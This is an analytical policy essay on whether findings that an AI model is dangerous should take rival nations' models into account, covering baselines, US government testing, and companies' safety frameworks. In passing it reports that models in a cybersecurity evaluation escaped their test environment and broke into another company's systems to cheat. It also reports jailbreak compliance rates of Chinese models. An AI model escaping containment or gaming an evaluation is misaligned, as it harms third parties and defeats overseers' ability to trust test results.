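# Should findings that an AI model is dangerous take rival nations' progress into account?

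## What a threshold finding is and where rivals can enter it

AI companies, some governments and a few independent organisations test new AI models for dangerous capabilities, usually before the public can use them. A test might check whether a model can break into a defended computer network without human help, or whether it can guide a beginner through making a virus. A threshold finding is the formal conclusion, based on such tests, that a model has or lacks a capability someone defined in advance as dangerous. The evaluator is the body that runs the tests and reaches the conclusion.

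Besides its test results, the evaluator may know something about models in other countries, and people disagree about what it should do with that knowledge. Suppose an American model can carry out a serious cyberattack from start to finish, and a Chinese company has already released a model that can do the same. Some argue that the danger exists anyway, so holding back the American model adds very little safety. Others argue that some rival is nearly always close behind, so an evaluator that takes rivals into account will never find a reason to stop anything. Under a compromise, the evaluator ignores rivals and a separate decision-maker weighs them afterwards.

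This argument is mostly about China, partly because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, so its developer cannot recall it.

### From test to halt

A threshold finding starts with a definition of the threshold, which has to name the harm and the actor as well as the model's skill. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, explains this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is what that actor already has, such as money, expertise, materials and staff, and an AI model can add rungs to it. A model that leaves a novice far below the gate might therefore lift a well-equipped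 laboratory over it.

Next the evaluator tests the model, either by setting it tasks or by giving people a task with and without its help. The finding depends heavily on the threshold's exact wording. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, also cited by Musheno, access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage lab work. Evaluators using the thresholds "helps a novice write a workable protocol" and "helps a novice finish the lab work" could easily reach opposite findings about the same model.

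Testers must then judge whether the model has passed the threshold, which is less mechanical than the word "threshold" suggests. Scores vary with the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the tester's skill, and no safe test can fully reproduce a classified network or an advanced laboratory. Scores can also be false. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into another company's systems, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. Sometimes testers can conclude only that they can't rule out that a model has passed the threshold. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter protections before it had determined whether the model had definitely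 passed the threshold that required them.

A positive finding normally leads to safeguards, meaning measures that limit misuse, theft or loss of control of the model. The developer might filter dangerous requests, guard the parameters more closely or restrict access to vetted customers. The final step is the halt decision, when someone decides whether to delay, restrict or stop the model, given the finding and the safeguards. A model that crosses a threshold can still go on sale if its safeguards are good enough.

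A rival's progress can enter this sequence in the definition of the threshold, in the finding or in the halt decision.

Rivals' progress can enter a finding through the threshold's definition. A threshold can be defined as "the model can do X" or as "the model can do X better than anything already available". An evaluator has to look at Chinese models to apply the second definition. Several AI companies use comparative wording like this in their safety frameworks.

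Rivals' progress can also affect the finding, even when the threshold is simply that a model can do X. An evaluator might see in tests that the model can do X but conclude that it does not cross the threshold because a rival's model can do X too. This is a rival-adjusted finding, one that depends on what rival nations' models can do. A blind finding would be the same whatever those models could do.

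Alternatively, the evaluator can report that the model crosses the threshold, and the official who makes the halt decision can release it anyway because a rival already has an equivalent model. The model reaches the public in all of these cases, but this is the only one in which the official who releases it has a finding that it is dangerous.

### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the baseline

Most of the disagreement involves the distinction between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total chance or amount of harm, whatever its source. Marginal risk is the difference a model makes to that total, measured against a baseline, which is the state of the world with which the evaluator compares the model.

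Williams and colleagues describe four of the many possible baselines: human performance on the same task, the world at an earlier date (for example, with only the models of 2023), the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. They explain that evaluators like marginal risk because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has the data to put a firm figure on the absolute chance, but a comparison can still be informative. European transport regulation uses the same idea in a principle called GAMAB, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

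Here is an invented example, with invented numbers. A country wants to know the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack in three situations.

| State of the world | Yearly chance of a catastrophic attack |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.10% |
| A rival's open-weight model is available | 0.30% |
| The rival's model and the domestic model are both available | 0.33% |

The domestic model adds 0.23 percentage points (0.33 − 0.10) over the no-AI baseline and 0.03 points (0.33 − 0.30) over the baseline in which the rival's model is already on thousands of hard drives. The first figure is nearly eight times the second, although the model and its test scores are the same in both calculations.

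Both subtractions are correct, but 0.20 of the 0.23 points come from the rival's model and would be there even if the domestic model were never released. To find what the domestic model alone would add to a world without AI, one would need a fourth number, the yearly chance with the domestic model and no rival, which the example doesn't give. If attackers would find the two models about equally useful, that number would be near 0.30%.

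Under a rule that is also invented, a model crosses the threshold if it adds more than 0.10 points to the yearly chance. The domestic model crosses it when measured against the no-AI baseline but not against the rival baseline, so the choice of baseline determines the finding in this case.

A rival's progress can still affect a finding based on a limit on absolute risk. If the limit is 0.20%, the rival's model has already pushed the risk above it before the domestic model arrives, so the rival's progress counts against the domestic model instead of in its favour. A threshold based only on capability avoids this. An evaluator can determine whether the model can take over a specified type of network, within a set time and with a set amount of human help, without knowing any of the three percentages.

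Evaluators sometimes consider more than a model's capability, and with good reason. Musheno recommends that they assess the additional risk a model creates "compared with the tools an actor already possesses", and likens this to the marginal-risk approach of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Taken literally, those tools include a free Chinese model on an attacker's laptop, even though the recommendation looks neutral about foreign models.

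### Who makes findings in the United States

Two bodies matter most: a small testing centre in the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service.

The Commerce Department set up the testing centre in November 2023, under President Joe Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said then that it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while keeping commercial AI systems secure by national security standards. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI manages voluntary testing agreements with AI companies, evaluates foreign AI models and in theory coordinates other agencies on AI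 risk. Congress has not written any of these duties into law.

That list has CAISI testing both American and foreign models, so it is the obvious place to compare them. Its access to American models also grew in 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI announced agreements in May to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, alongside renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

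In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. In November, the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the division had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Outsiders now have few recent documents from which to judge whether CAISI weighs American results against Chinese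 ones.

President Donald Trump signed the executive order, number 14409, on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register published its full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave a group of senior officials, including the Treasury secretary and the NSA director, 60 days to do two things.

The first was to develop a classified benchmarking process for "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others. This is a full threshold finding, but it covers only cyber capability, not biological weapons or loss of control. The Commerce Department consults on the design through the director of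 NIST, but CAISI does not appear in section 3.

The officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can use it to ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. The company can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

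The order creates a finding and attaches early access to it, but it contains no halt decision. Section 3 doesn't mention foreign models. The NSA director has no instruction either to consider or to ignore what China's models can do when setting or applying the threshold. The order's statement of purpose does refer to rivals, in phrases about leading the world, "global AI dominance" and theft by adversaries, but these are hard to read as a testing rule.

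Because the criteria are classified, outsiders can't easily fill the gap. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside party to catch mistakes. No one outside government could tell whether the director was measuring American models against Chinese ones.

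### The order since August 2026

No published criterion mentions foreign models because the government has published no criteria. A White House official said in early August that the framework was complete by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that the administration did not plan to release it.

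The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the text on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government first released 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October it answered again and withheld everything. The index accompanying that response lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*).

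The same index suggests that the system is in use. It lists 28 messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government was therefore clearing partners about five weeks before the date on the framework. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners. A link between the messages and this release is a natural guess, but the public description of the messages does not specify a model.

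Outsiders know the framework's content only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on it, who say a covered frontier model is one that is closed-source, has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or what counts as a national security risk.

The undefined phrase "state-of-the-art" could introduce a comparison with rivals. If it means the best in the world, an American model that trails a Chinese one might escape coverage, however good it is at breaking into networks. If it means the best closed American models, Chinese progress makes no difference. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner calls "frontier" a "moving relative benchmark". Under such a benchmark, a model could drop out of coverage without becoming any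 less capable, because newer models had overtaken it. Whether the NSA's classified threshold works this way is unknown. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved which models the framework covers.

Halt decisions have been made outside the order's text. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models out of public access. The request that limited GPT-5.6 followed two weeks later, and in July the administration cleared that model for a broad launch. Conner calls the result de facto licensing. No fixed group makes these decisions. Various administration officials share the review under the framework, and in October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter,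 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members.

The framework does not cover Chinese models. It excludes open models and depends on companies that choose to cooperate with Washington. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy describes limits on the use of Chinese models as a separate fight over access and procurement, still under negotiation. The NSA can therefore make a finding about an American model under this framework without anyone having made one about its Chinese competitor. An official who wants to compare the two has to get evidence about the Chinese model elsewhere, such as from CAISI's tests of foreign models or intelligence reporting.

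## The case for counting what rivals already have

People who want these findings to take rivals' progress into account usually make two arguments. The first is that restricting a domestic model prevents very little harm if attackers can already get a comparable one. The second is that a halt gives up some of the country's lead, keeps a useful tool from the people who defend computer networks, and lets less careful developers decide how fast the field moves. The arguments rely on different facts, so a person can accept one and reject the other.

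The invented figures from earlier show how the harm and cost arguments fit together. With the rival's open-weight model already available, a halt would keep the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack at 0.30% instead of 0.33%, a benefit of 0.03 percentage points. Without the rival's model, the same halt would reduce the chance by about 0.20 points, if attackers found the two models equally useful. The harm argument is that the rival has shrunk the benefit of halting from 0.20 points to 0.03, and the cost argument is that 0.03 points may not be enough to justify the drawbacks of a halt.

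The benefits lost by halting a release can include safety. Suppose defenders could use the domestic model to fix enough security flaws to cut the yearly chance by 0.05 percentage points. Releasing the model would then bring the total down to 0.28%, and a halt would leave the country less safe than a release.

### If attackers already have an equivalent

The harm argument was first made about open-weight models rather than China. In late 2023, the Biden administration ordered a report on the benefits and risks of these models, and some researchers were warning that criminals would use them for scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues replied in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) that the "critical question" was how much risk open models added compared with closed models or older technology. They thought the evidence of added risk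 was still quite limited.

A few months later Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the question into a method. ("Foundation models" are large general-purpose AI models.) An analyst who wants to assess one kind of misuse goes through six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
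3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily new or better defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues give a biological example of why the comparison matters. A language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the internet. They cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding what they would need for a biological attack. Those results are now old, and the newer study of virus-recovery protocols that Musheno cites did find a large advantage. Both results are compatible with the method, which requires a comparison but doesn't assume its outcome.

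Kapoor and colleagues also applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They allowed that the six studies might be right about the danger, but said the studies did not on their own show that open models had increased it.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two cases and reached opposite conclusions about whether open models add much risk. They judged the added risk to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers had long had free tools for this and defenders could use AI to find and fix the same flaws. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models let non-experts produce images of a specific person, and some of these models run on a phone.

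The reassuring result about security flaws depended on an assumption, stated by Kapoor and colleagues, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By April 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find software flaws and chain them together without human help, and it gave only selected partners access. An analyst who applied the six steps today could not simply reuse the 2024 answer.

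Since 2024 the roles of open and closed models in this argument have reversed. Kapoor and colleagues asked whether an open model added anything to a world that already had closed models and web search. Now the model being assessed is usually a closed American one, and the baseline includes open Chinese ones. This arguably makes the argument stronger, because an open model, unlike a closed one, cannot be withdrawn, so whatever the Chinese models make possible will stay possible. The same reasoning also appears in guidance for evaluators, including Musheno's guide and the NIST approach he compares it to.

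Biologists sometimes reason like this too. Williams and colleagues point out that if several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, whereas work on a new pathogen creates a new risk. They add that biosecurity research, unlike frontier AI, is strictly regulated. They also doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The virus is the better comparison for misuse, because an attacker can choose where to get a virus or a model, while a passenger on an unsafe plane is no safer because a more dangerous plane exists.

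The argument changes a little when a government makes it. A company can't force its competitors to adopt safeguards, so it may treat all their models as part of its baseline. A government, however, has power over every developer in its territory. If two American companies each cited the other's lack of safeguards to justify its own, the US government could require safeguards from both. Its baseline should therefore include only models it can't control, such as a Chinese model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

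This argument depends on the assumption that an attacker who could not use the American model would do about as much harm with the Chinese one. If the Chinese model is slower, less reliable or harder to run, a halt prevents more harm than the argument implies.

### What a halt costs

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues in detail for protecting the American lead. Anthropic expects AI to become powerful enough to alter the balance of power between countries and thinks the political systems that build the strongest models first will shape the rules for everyone else. Its main worry is the Chinese Communist Party, which already uses AI for censorship and surveillance. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview before an American one did, the party would have had first access to it and could have used it to get further into critical American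 infrastructure.

The paper also reports that the team behind the Firefox web browser, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as its monthly average for 2025. If Anthropic had shelved the model completely, those bugs would presumably have stayed in the browser for longer, and an attacker with a comparable model could have found them.

But Firefox got this help while the model was unavailable to the public. Restricting a model is a halt decision too, and this one let some defenders keep using the tool. The Firefox figure is good evidence against stopping such a model altogether, but much weaker evidence against limiting who can use it. Limiting access still does some of the same harm, because a small software company or a hospital that isn't a partner has to wait.

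For the claim that less careful developers would set the pace, Anthropic offers several comparisons:

- Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.
- When CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.
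- An independent assessment from April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse dangerous requests about such weapons far more often than American frontier models did.

These figures support the claim that Chinese models have weaker safeguards, but they are weaker evidence of what a halt would change. An attacker who wants a model that refuses nothing would probably choose the Chinese one even if the American one were on sale. A halt would have more effect on ordinary customers. Businesses that could not get the American model might build on a Chinese one, and its developer would gain the revenue and influence over industry standards. That loss is real, but it builds up slowly and depends on how long the halt lasts.

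Anthropic treats this as a reason for Washington to tighten controls on advanced chips, stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and speed up the use of AI in democracies, not as a reason for evaluators to be more lenient. It says Chinese models are close behind because of talent, loopholes in the chip controls and this copying, and does not list American safety measures among the causes. Anyone who cites the paper against halts must also assume that halts would lose the United States a significant part of its lead.

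Anthropic even gives a reason to think a lead would make halts easier. If American and Chinese companies were about equally advanced, it warns, they would feel more pressure to release models "without taking prudent pre-deployment safety measures", and governments might avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. On this view, a country well ahead of its rivals has time to stop and check a dangerous model. Anthropic hopes the policies it supports could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also sells the models that would benefit from these policies, so its estimates of what is at stake deserve some caution.

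A recent pause at OpenAI gives a rough idea of how much pausing can set a developer back. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It was improving its security after its models broke out of a test environment in July, and it had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

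OpenAI accepted these drawbacks without mentioning rivals. Two weeks is also short compared with a lead of a year or more. But the company chose this partial pause and could end it when it liked. A government halt with no end date could do much more damage, and it might apply to only one company while its competitors carried on.

The two arguments are also in tension. The harm argument is strongest when a rival's model is as good as the domestic one, but then the country has no lead to protect. A halt could still put it behind. If the country has a lead, its newest model can do things that no rival's model can, and holding it back prevents harm until rivals catch up. With a lead of six months, a halt could give defenders up to six months to fix flaws before attackers got a comparable tool from abroad, but the country would give up that much of its lead. Someone who argues both that China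 already has the dangerous capability and that America must protect its lead should explain what the lead consists of.

### What companies have already written down

Several AI companies have rules that let other developers' models affect how they treat their own. These rules do not mention nations, so a Chinese model counts the same as an American one, and Chinese progress can affect an American company's decisions.

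The most explicit provision is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2025. OpenAI uses two capability levels. A model with "High" capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability creates a new route with no ready precedent. Both levels require safeguards. But another developer might develop or release a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI may then lower its own requirements if it meets four conditions:

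- It can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened.
- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." However, the minimum it sets is relative to the other developer's safeguards. If that developer's model has no working safeguards, OpenAI could satisfy the condition with rather weak ones and would then be constrained mainly by the second condition.

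The harm argument also doesn't support including "develop" in the phrase "develop or release". An ordinary criminal can't use a model that a rival has developed but kept to itself, so that model doesn't make it pointless to restrict OpenAI's. OpenAI's own summary, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only a developer that "releases" a high-risk system, which fits the argument better.

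The OpenAI framework also takes rivals into account in a less conspicuous way. When an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and the safeguards on them. The four conditions apply when OpenAI lowers its requirements, not to this routine assessment. A rival's model could therefore make safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements.

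Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, gives rivals a similar role. Google considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them when deciding whether to accept the misuse risk that remains after safeguards. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low", which is almost exactly the harm argument.

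Google has separate rules for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research, a capability it groups with misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. The considerations it names for releasing those models include how well the safeguards work and how the model tends to behave, but not what other public models can do. The list is not exhaustive, but the omission makes sense. A person who wants to do harm can switch from one model to another, but the existence of an equally unreliable Chinese model would not make Google's own model any less likely to cause harm by acting against instructions.

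The harm argument is most convincing when applied to security against theft. If anyone can download an equally capable model for free, a thief gains little by stealing a closed one. Google may lower its recommended security level when its model is not meaningfully different from "other publicly available models that have weaker security applied". The literal wording could cover closed models that the public can use only through a website. Such models are a weaker reason to lower security, because a thief would still have to break into the other company to get the parameters.

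The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a narrower version of this rule. As Williams and colleagues read it, Commitment 6, on security, lets a company assess its security risk relative to open models. They found it less clear whether a company could make the same comparison for the safety measures in Commitment 5, which limit what users can do with the model. The narrower rule is better justified because a thief could get an open model without stealing anything.

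Meta has moved away from this kind of comparison, though not completely. Williams and colleagues report that under its 2025 framework, a model met the "critical" threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not happen without "this particular model". Under that wording, an equivalent Chinese model could keep an American one below the threshold.

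The 2026 version of Meta's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps the phrase "uniquely enable" but gives it a smaller role. A model now reaches the critical threshold if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, or if releasing it could "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot reduce the risk. A model that would not uniquely enable such a scenario still reaches the "high" threshold if releasing it could substantially contribute to one, and Meta must then reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" before release.

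Meta also compares its models with a group of similar ones, including other companies' models. It tests those as well and uses the results to predict how its own model will perform and what risks to expect. If a similar model is good at hacking, Meta has a reason to test its own model more thoroughly, whereas under the harm argument the same fact would be a reason to relax.

Other companies had looser wording when Williams and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2025. Microsoft considered how much a model added to what people could do with other tools, including "currently available open-weights models". Amazon looked for a "material 'uplift'" beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other AI models. At least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks made some reference to competitors' models, as Anthropic did in its Responsible Scaling Policy.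 None of them openly gave competitive pressure as a reason for doing so, although Williams and colleagues suspect it plays a part.

It is unclear whether any company has lowered its safeguards under one of these provisions. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and that it needed stronger safeguards. Google has made no similar promise about its list of considerations, so it could give weight to a rival's model without outsiders noticing.

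### In the finding or in the halt decision

OpenAI and Google both consider rivals' models, but mostly after they have decided what their own model can do. OpenAI's advisory group uses test results and other evidence about a model to determine whether that model has crossed a capability threshold. The group considers other companies' models later, when it discusses safeguards. The Astra finding followed this pattern. OpenAI rated the model Critical because, given suitable tools and access, it could discover new security flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of hardened targets with little human direction. That description would still be true if a Chinese model could do the same.

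Google's misuse thresholds do not take rivals' models into account. Under a footnote, a model crosses one of these thresholds if it could add enough expected harm "relative to a baseline without generative AI", so a new Chinese model cannot change the baseline. Such a model can only affect whether Google accepts the risk of releasing a model that has crossed a threshold.

A fixed date has much the same effect. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, the middle tier for chemical and biological risk compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. The middle tier for cyberattacks has no such date. A model belongs there if it gives small organisations substantial help by "removing existing bottlenecks" to larger operations. If a Chinese model had already removed those bottlenecks, an evaluator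 could argue that OpenAI's model had none left to remove. OpenAI may not intend this reading.

Meta's surviving "uniquely enable" test does require evaluators to consider rivals' models, since they can't tell whether a model is unique without looking at others. The Microsoft and Amazon wording and Musheno's recommendation could have the same effect, depending on whether the evaluator treats a rival's model as an existing tool.

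The harm argument can support either approach, depending on what the threshold measures. It is a claim about risk, and measuring risk is part of an evaluator's job. If the threshold measures added risk, an evaluator who ignored a rival's free and equally capable model would get the wrong answer. If it measures what the evaluated model can do, the rival's model matters only when someone decides how to respond to the finding.

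Most of the argument about what is lost by halting a model belongs only in the decision whether to halt. An evaluator can't learn from testing whether a model can break into a network how much a national lead is worth, or how much of it the country should give up for safety. Kapoor and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2024, when they warned that their method was not a complete guide to release decisions because it could not weigh benefits against added risk and did not count what society loses when a developer holds a model back. The benefit to defenders is a partial exception. In the fifth step of their method, an evaluator considers how defences could improve, including with the help of AI, and so would consider a case like Firefox as part of the risk.

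So a person can accept both arguments and still want evaluators to report a model's capabilities without regard to China. An evaluator who declared a model below a capability threshold because a Chinese company had a similar model would go further than either OpenAI or Google does in its own rules.

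## The case for judging the model on the evidence alone

Supporters of blind findings want evaluators to report, without considering China, what a model can do. A supporter could still favor releasing a dangerous American model because a Chinese equivalent exists, provided that the officials who release it know that it is dangerous.

### What a rival's release changes

Suppose an American model takes control of a copy of a hospital's computer network in four hours, with no human help, and an evaluator finds that the model is dangerous. The next morning a Chinese company releases a model that is just as good. The American model can still take over the network in four hours. If the evaluator withdrew its finding, it would do so without having learned anything new about the American model.

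The reverse could happen too. An evaluator might clear an American model because the public can use an equally capable Chinese one through a website, and the Chinese company might then shut its model down. The American model would now cross the threshold, even though its parameters and test scores had not changed.

Adjusting findings for rivals' progress also hides information. An official who learns only that a model is below the threshold can't tell whether the model is weak or its rivals are strong. If officials instead received a finding based only on the model and a separate report on Chinese models, they could make the comparison themselves.

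All of this assumes that the threshold measures capability. Musheno's CSIS guide instead calls a skill dangerous when it removes or reduces an obstacle to a realistic attack. A free Chinese model may already have done that, so the finding could depend on rivals' progress. A fixed baseline, like the one Google uses for misuse, would prevent this, but it becomes outdated. If new models are compared with the tools of 2021, almost all of them may eventually pass the threshold, and officials will learn very little from a positive finding.

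So whoever writes the threshold largely decides whether the finding can be blind, and does so before any testing starts.

### Who needs the finding

A hospital's security staff need to know what attackers can now do, whether they use an American or a Chinese model. In the invented example from earlier, the country should plan its defences for the full 0.33% yearly chance of an attack, even though an evaluator who counted the rival's model would clear the American one for adding only 0.03 percentage points.

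Companies that make DNA to order can turn a digital design into physical material, so screening their orders is an important defence. The US health department issued a screening framework in 2023, and Musheno reports that an update due in August 2025 is still unfinished. If tests show that a model can help someone design a pathogen, officials have a reason to finish that update, whichever country built the model and whether or not anyone halts it.

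Even a company that was prepared to relax its safeguards because of rivals saw a need to report the total risk from AI. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Williams and colleagues quote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. It would also "acknowledge the overall level of risk posed by AI systems (including ours)" and press the US government to reduce it. Anthropic could not have kept that promise if its findings had left out harms that its rivals had already made possible.

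Foreign governments also have hospitals and power grids to protect, and they may have to rely on American findings if they have no testing centre that can examine an unreleased American model. Findings also matter in diplomacy. An American negotiator who wanted China to restrict a certain kind of model would first have to argue that such models are dangerous, which would be awkward if American evaluators had cleared similar American models because China already had them.

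### What evaluators are good at

Skill at testing models doesn't qualify an evaluator's staff to predict how Beijing would respond to a halt, let alone to decide what a national lead is worth. If they work their guesses into a technical finding, outsiders will see only the finding and can't dispute the guesses.

This argument is weaker for the NSA than for a testing laboratory, because the NSA is an intelligence agency and probably knows more about Chinese models than almost anyone else outside China. But knowing what China has built doesn't settle how much risk Americans should accept to stay ahead. Voters can remove a president who gets that wrong, but they can't remove the NSA director.

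Evaluators may also be under pressure to reach a convenient answer. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safety measures or underrate a competitor's, and that competition can make both mistakes more likely. A government evaluator could face similar pressure in an administration that has made AI dominance a goal.

### When both sides become dangerous together

Suppose that either model in the invented example would alone raise the yearly chance of an attack from 0.10% to 0.30%, and that both together would raise it to 0.33%. An American evaluator who takes the Chinese model as given calculates that the American model adds 0.03 points. A Chinese evaluator who takes the American model as given gets the same answer for the Chinese one. Both calculations are correct, and both models stay under the limit of 0.10 points. But together the models add 0.23 points, and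 the two findings account for only 0.06 of them, so neither government receives a warning about the remaining 0.17.

Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in negligence law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause cancer. Each company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure at its mine, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. But protecting the worker at just one mine would not have prevented the cancer, and halting just one model might not prevent an attack, so the comparison supports reporting the danger more strongly than it supports a halt by one country.

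Some risks add up, so a rival's model doesn't justify clearing a new one, even if the evaluator counts only the risk the new model adds. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the total risk. An evaluator who cleared the second model because the first already existed would have overlooked that increase.

The two countries may also reach the danger point in small steps, as each compares its new model with the other's latest. This is one form of baseline drift, the rise in accepted risk when evaluators compare each new model only with the latest released models.

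### Massachusetts v. EPA

The closest legal precedent is about car exhaust. In 1999, 19 private organisations asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles under the Clean Air Act. The Act requires the head of the EPA to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that "in his judgment" causes or contributes to air pollution which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare. Lawyers call a judgment that a pollutant does this an endangerment finding. It resembles a threshold finding, except that it obliges the EPA to regulate.

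The EPA refused the request in 2003. It said it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases and that doing so would be unwise even if it had. Massachusetts and other states joined the challenge, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the agency five to four in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). China and India came up in two parts of the case.

One issue was standing. To sue, a person must have suffered a harm that the defendant helped cause and that a court could help remedy. Massachusetts said that rising seas were taking its coastal land. The EPA replied that its refusal to regulate American vehicles contributed too little to this harm to justify a lawsuit, especially since growing emissions from developing countries, particularly China and India, would probably offset any domestic cut.

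Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, answered that governments rarely solve huge problems all at once and that a small step can be worth taking. This step was not very small, since American transport had emitted more than 1.7 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide in 1999, over 6% of the world total. He wrote that a domestic cut would slow the growth of global emissions "no matter what happens elsewhere."

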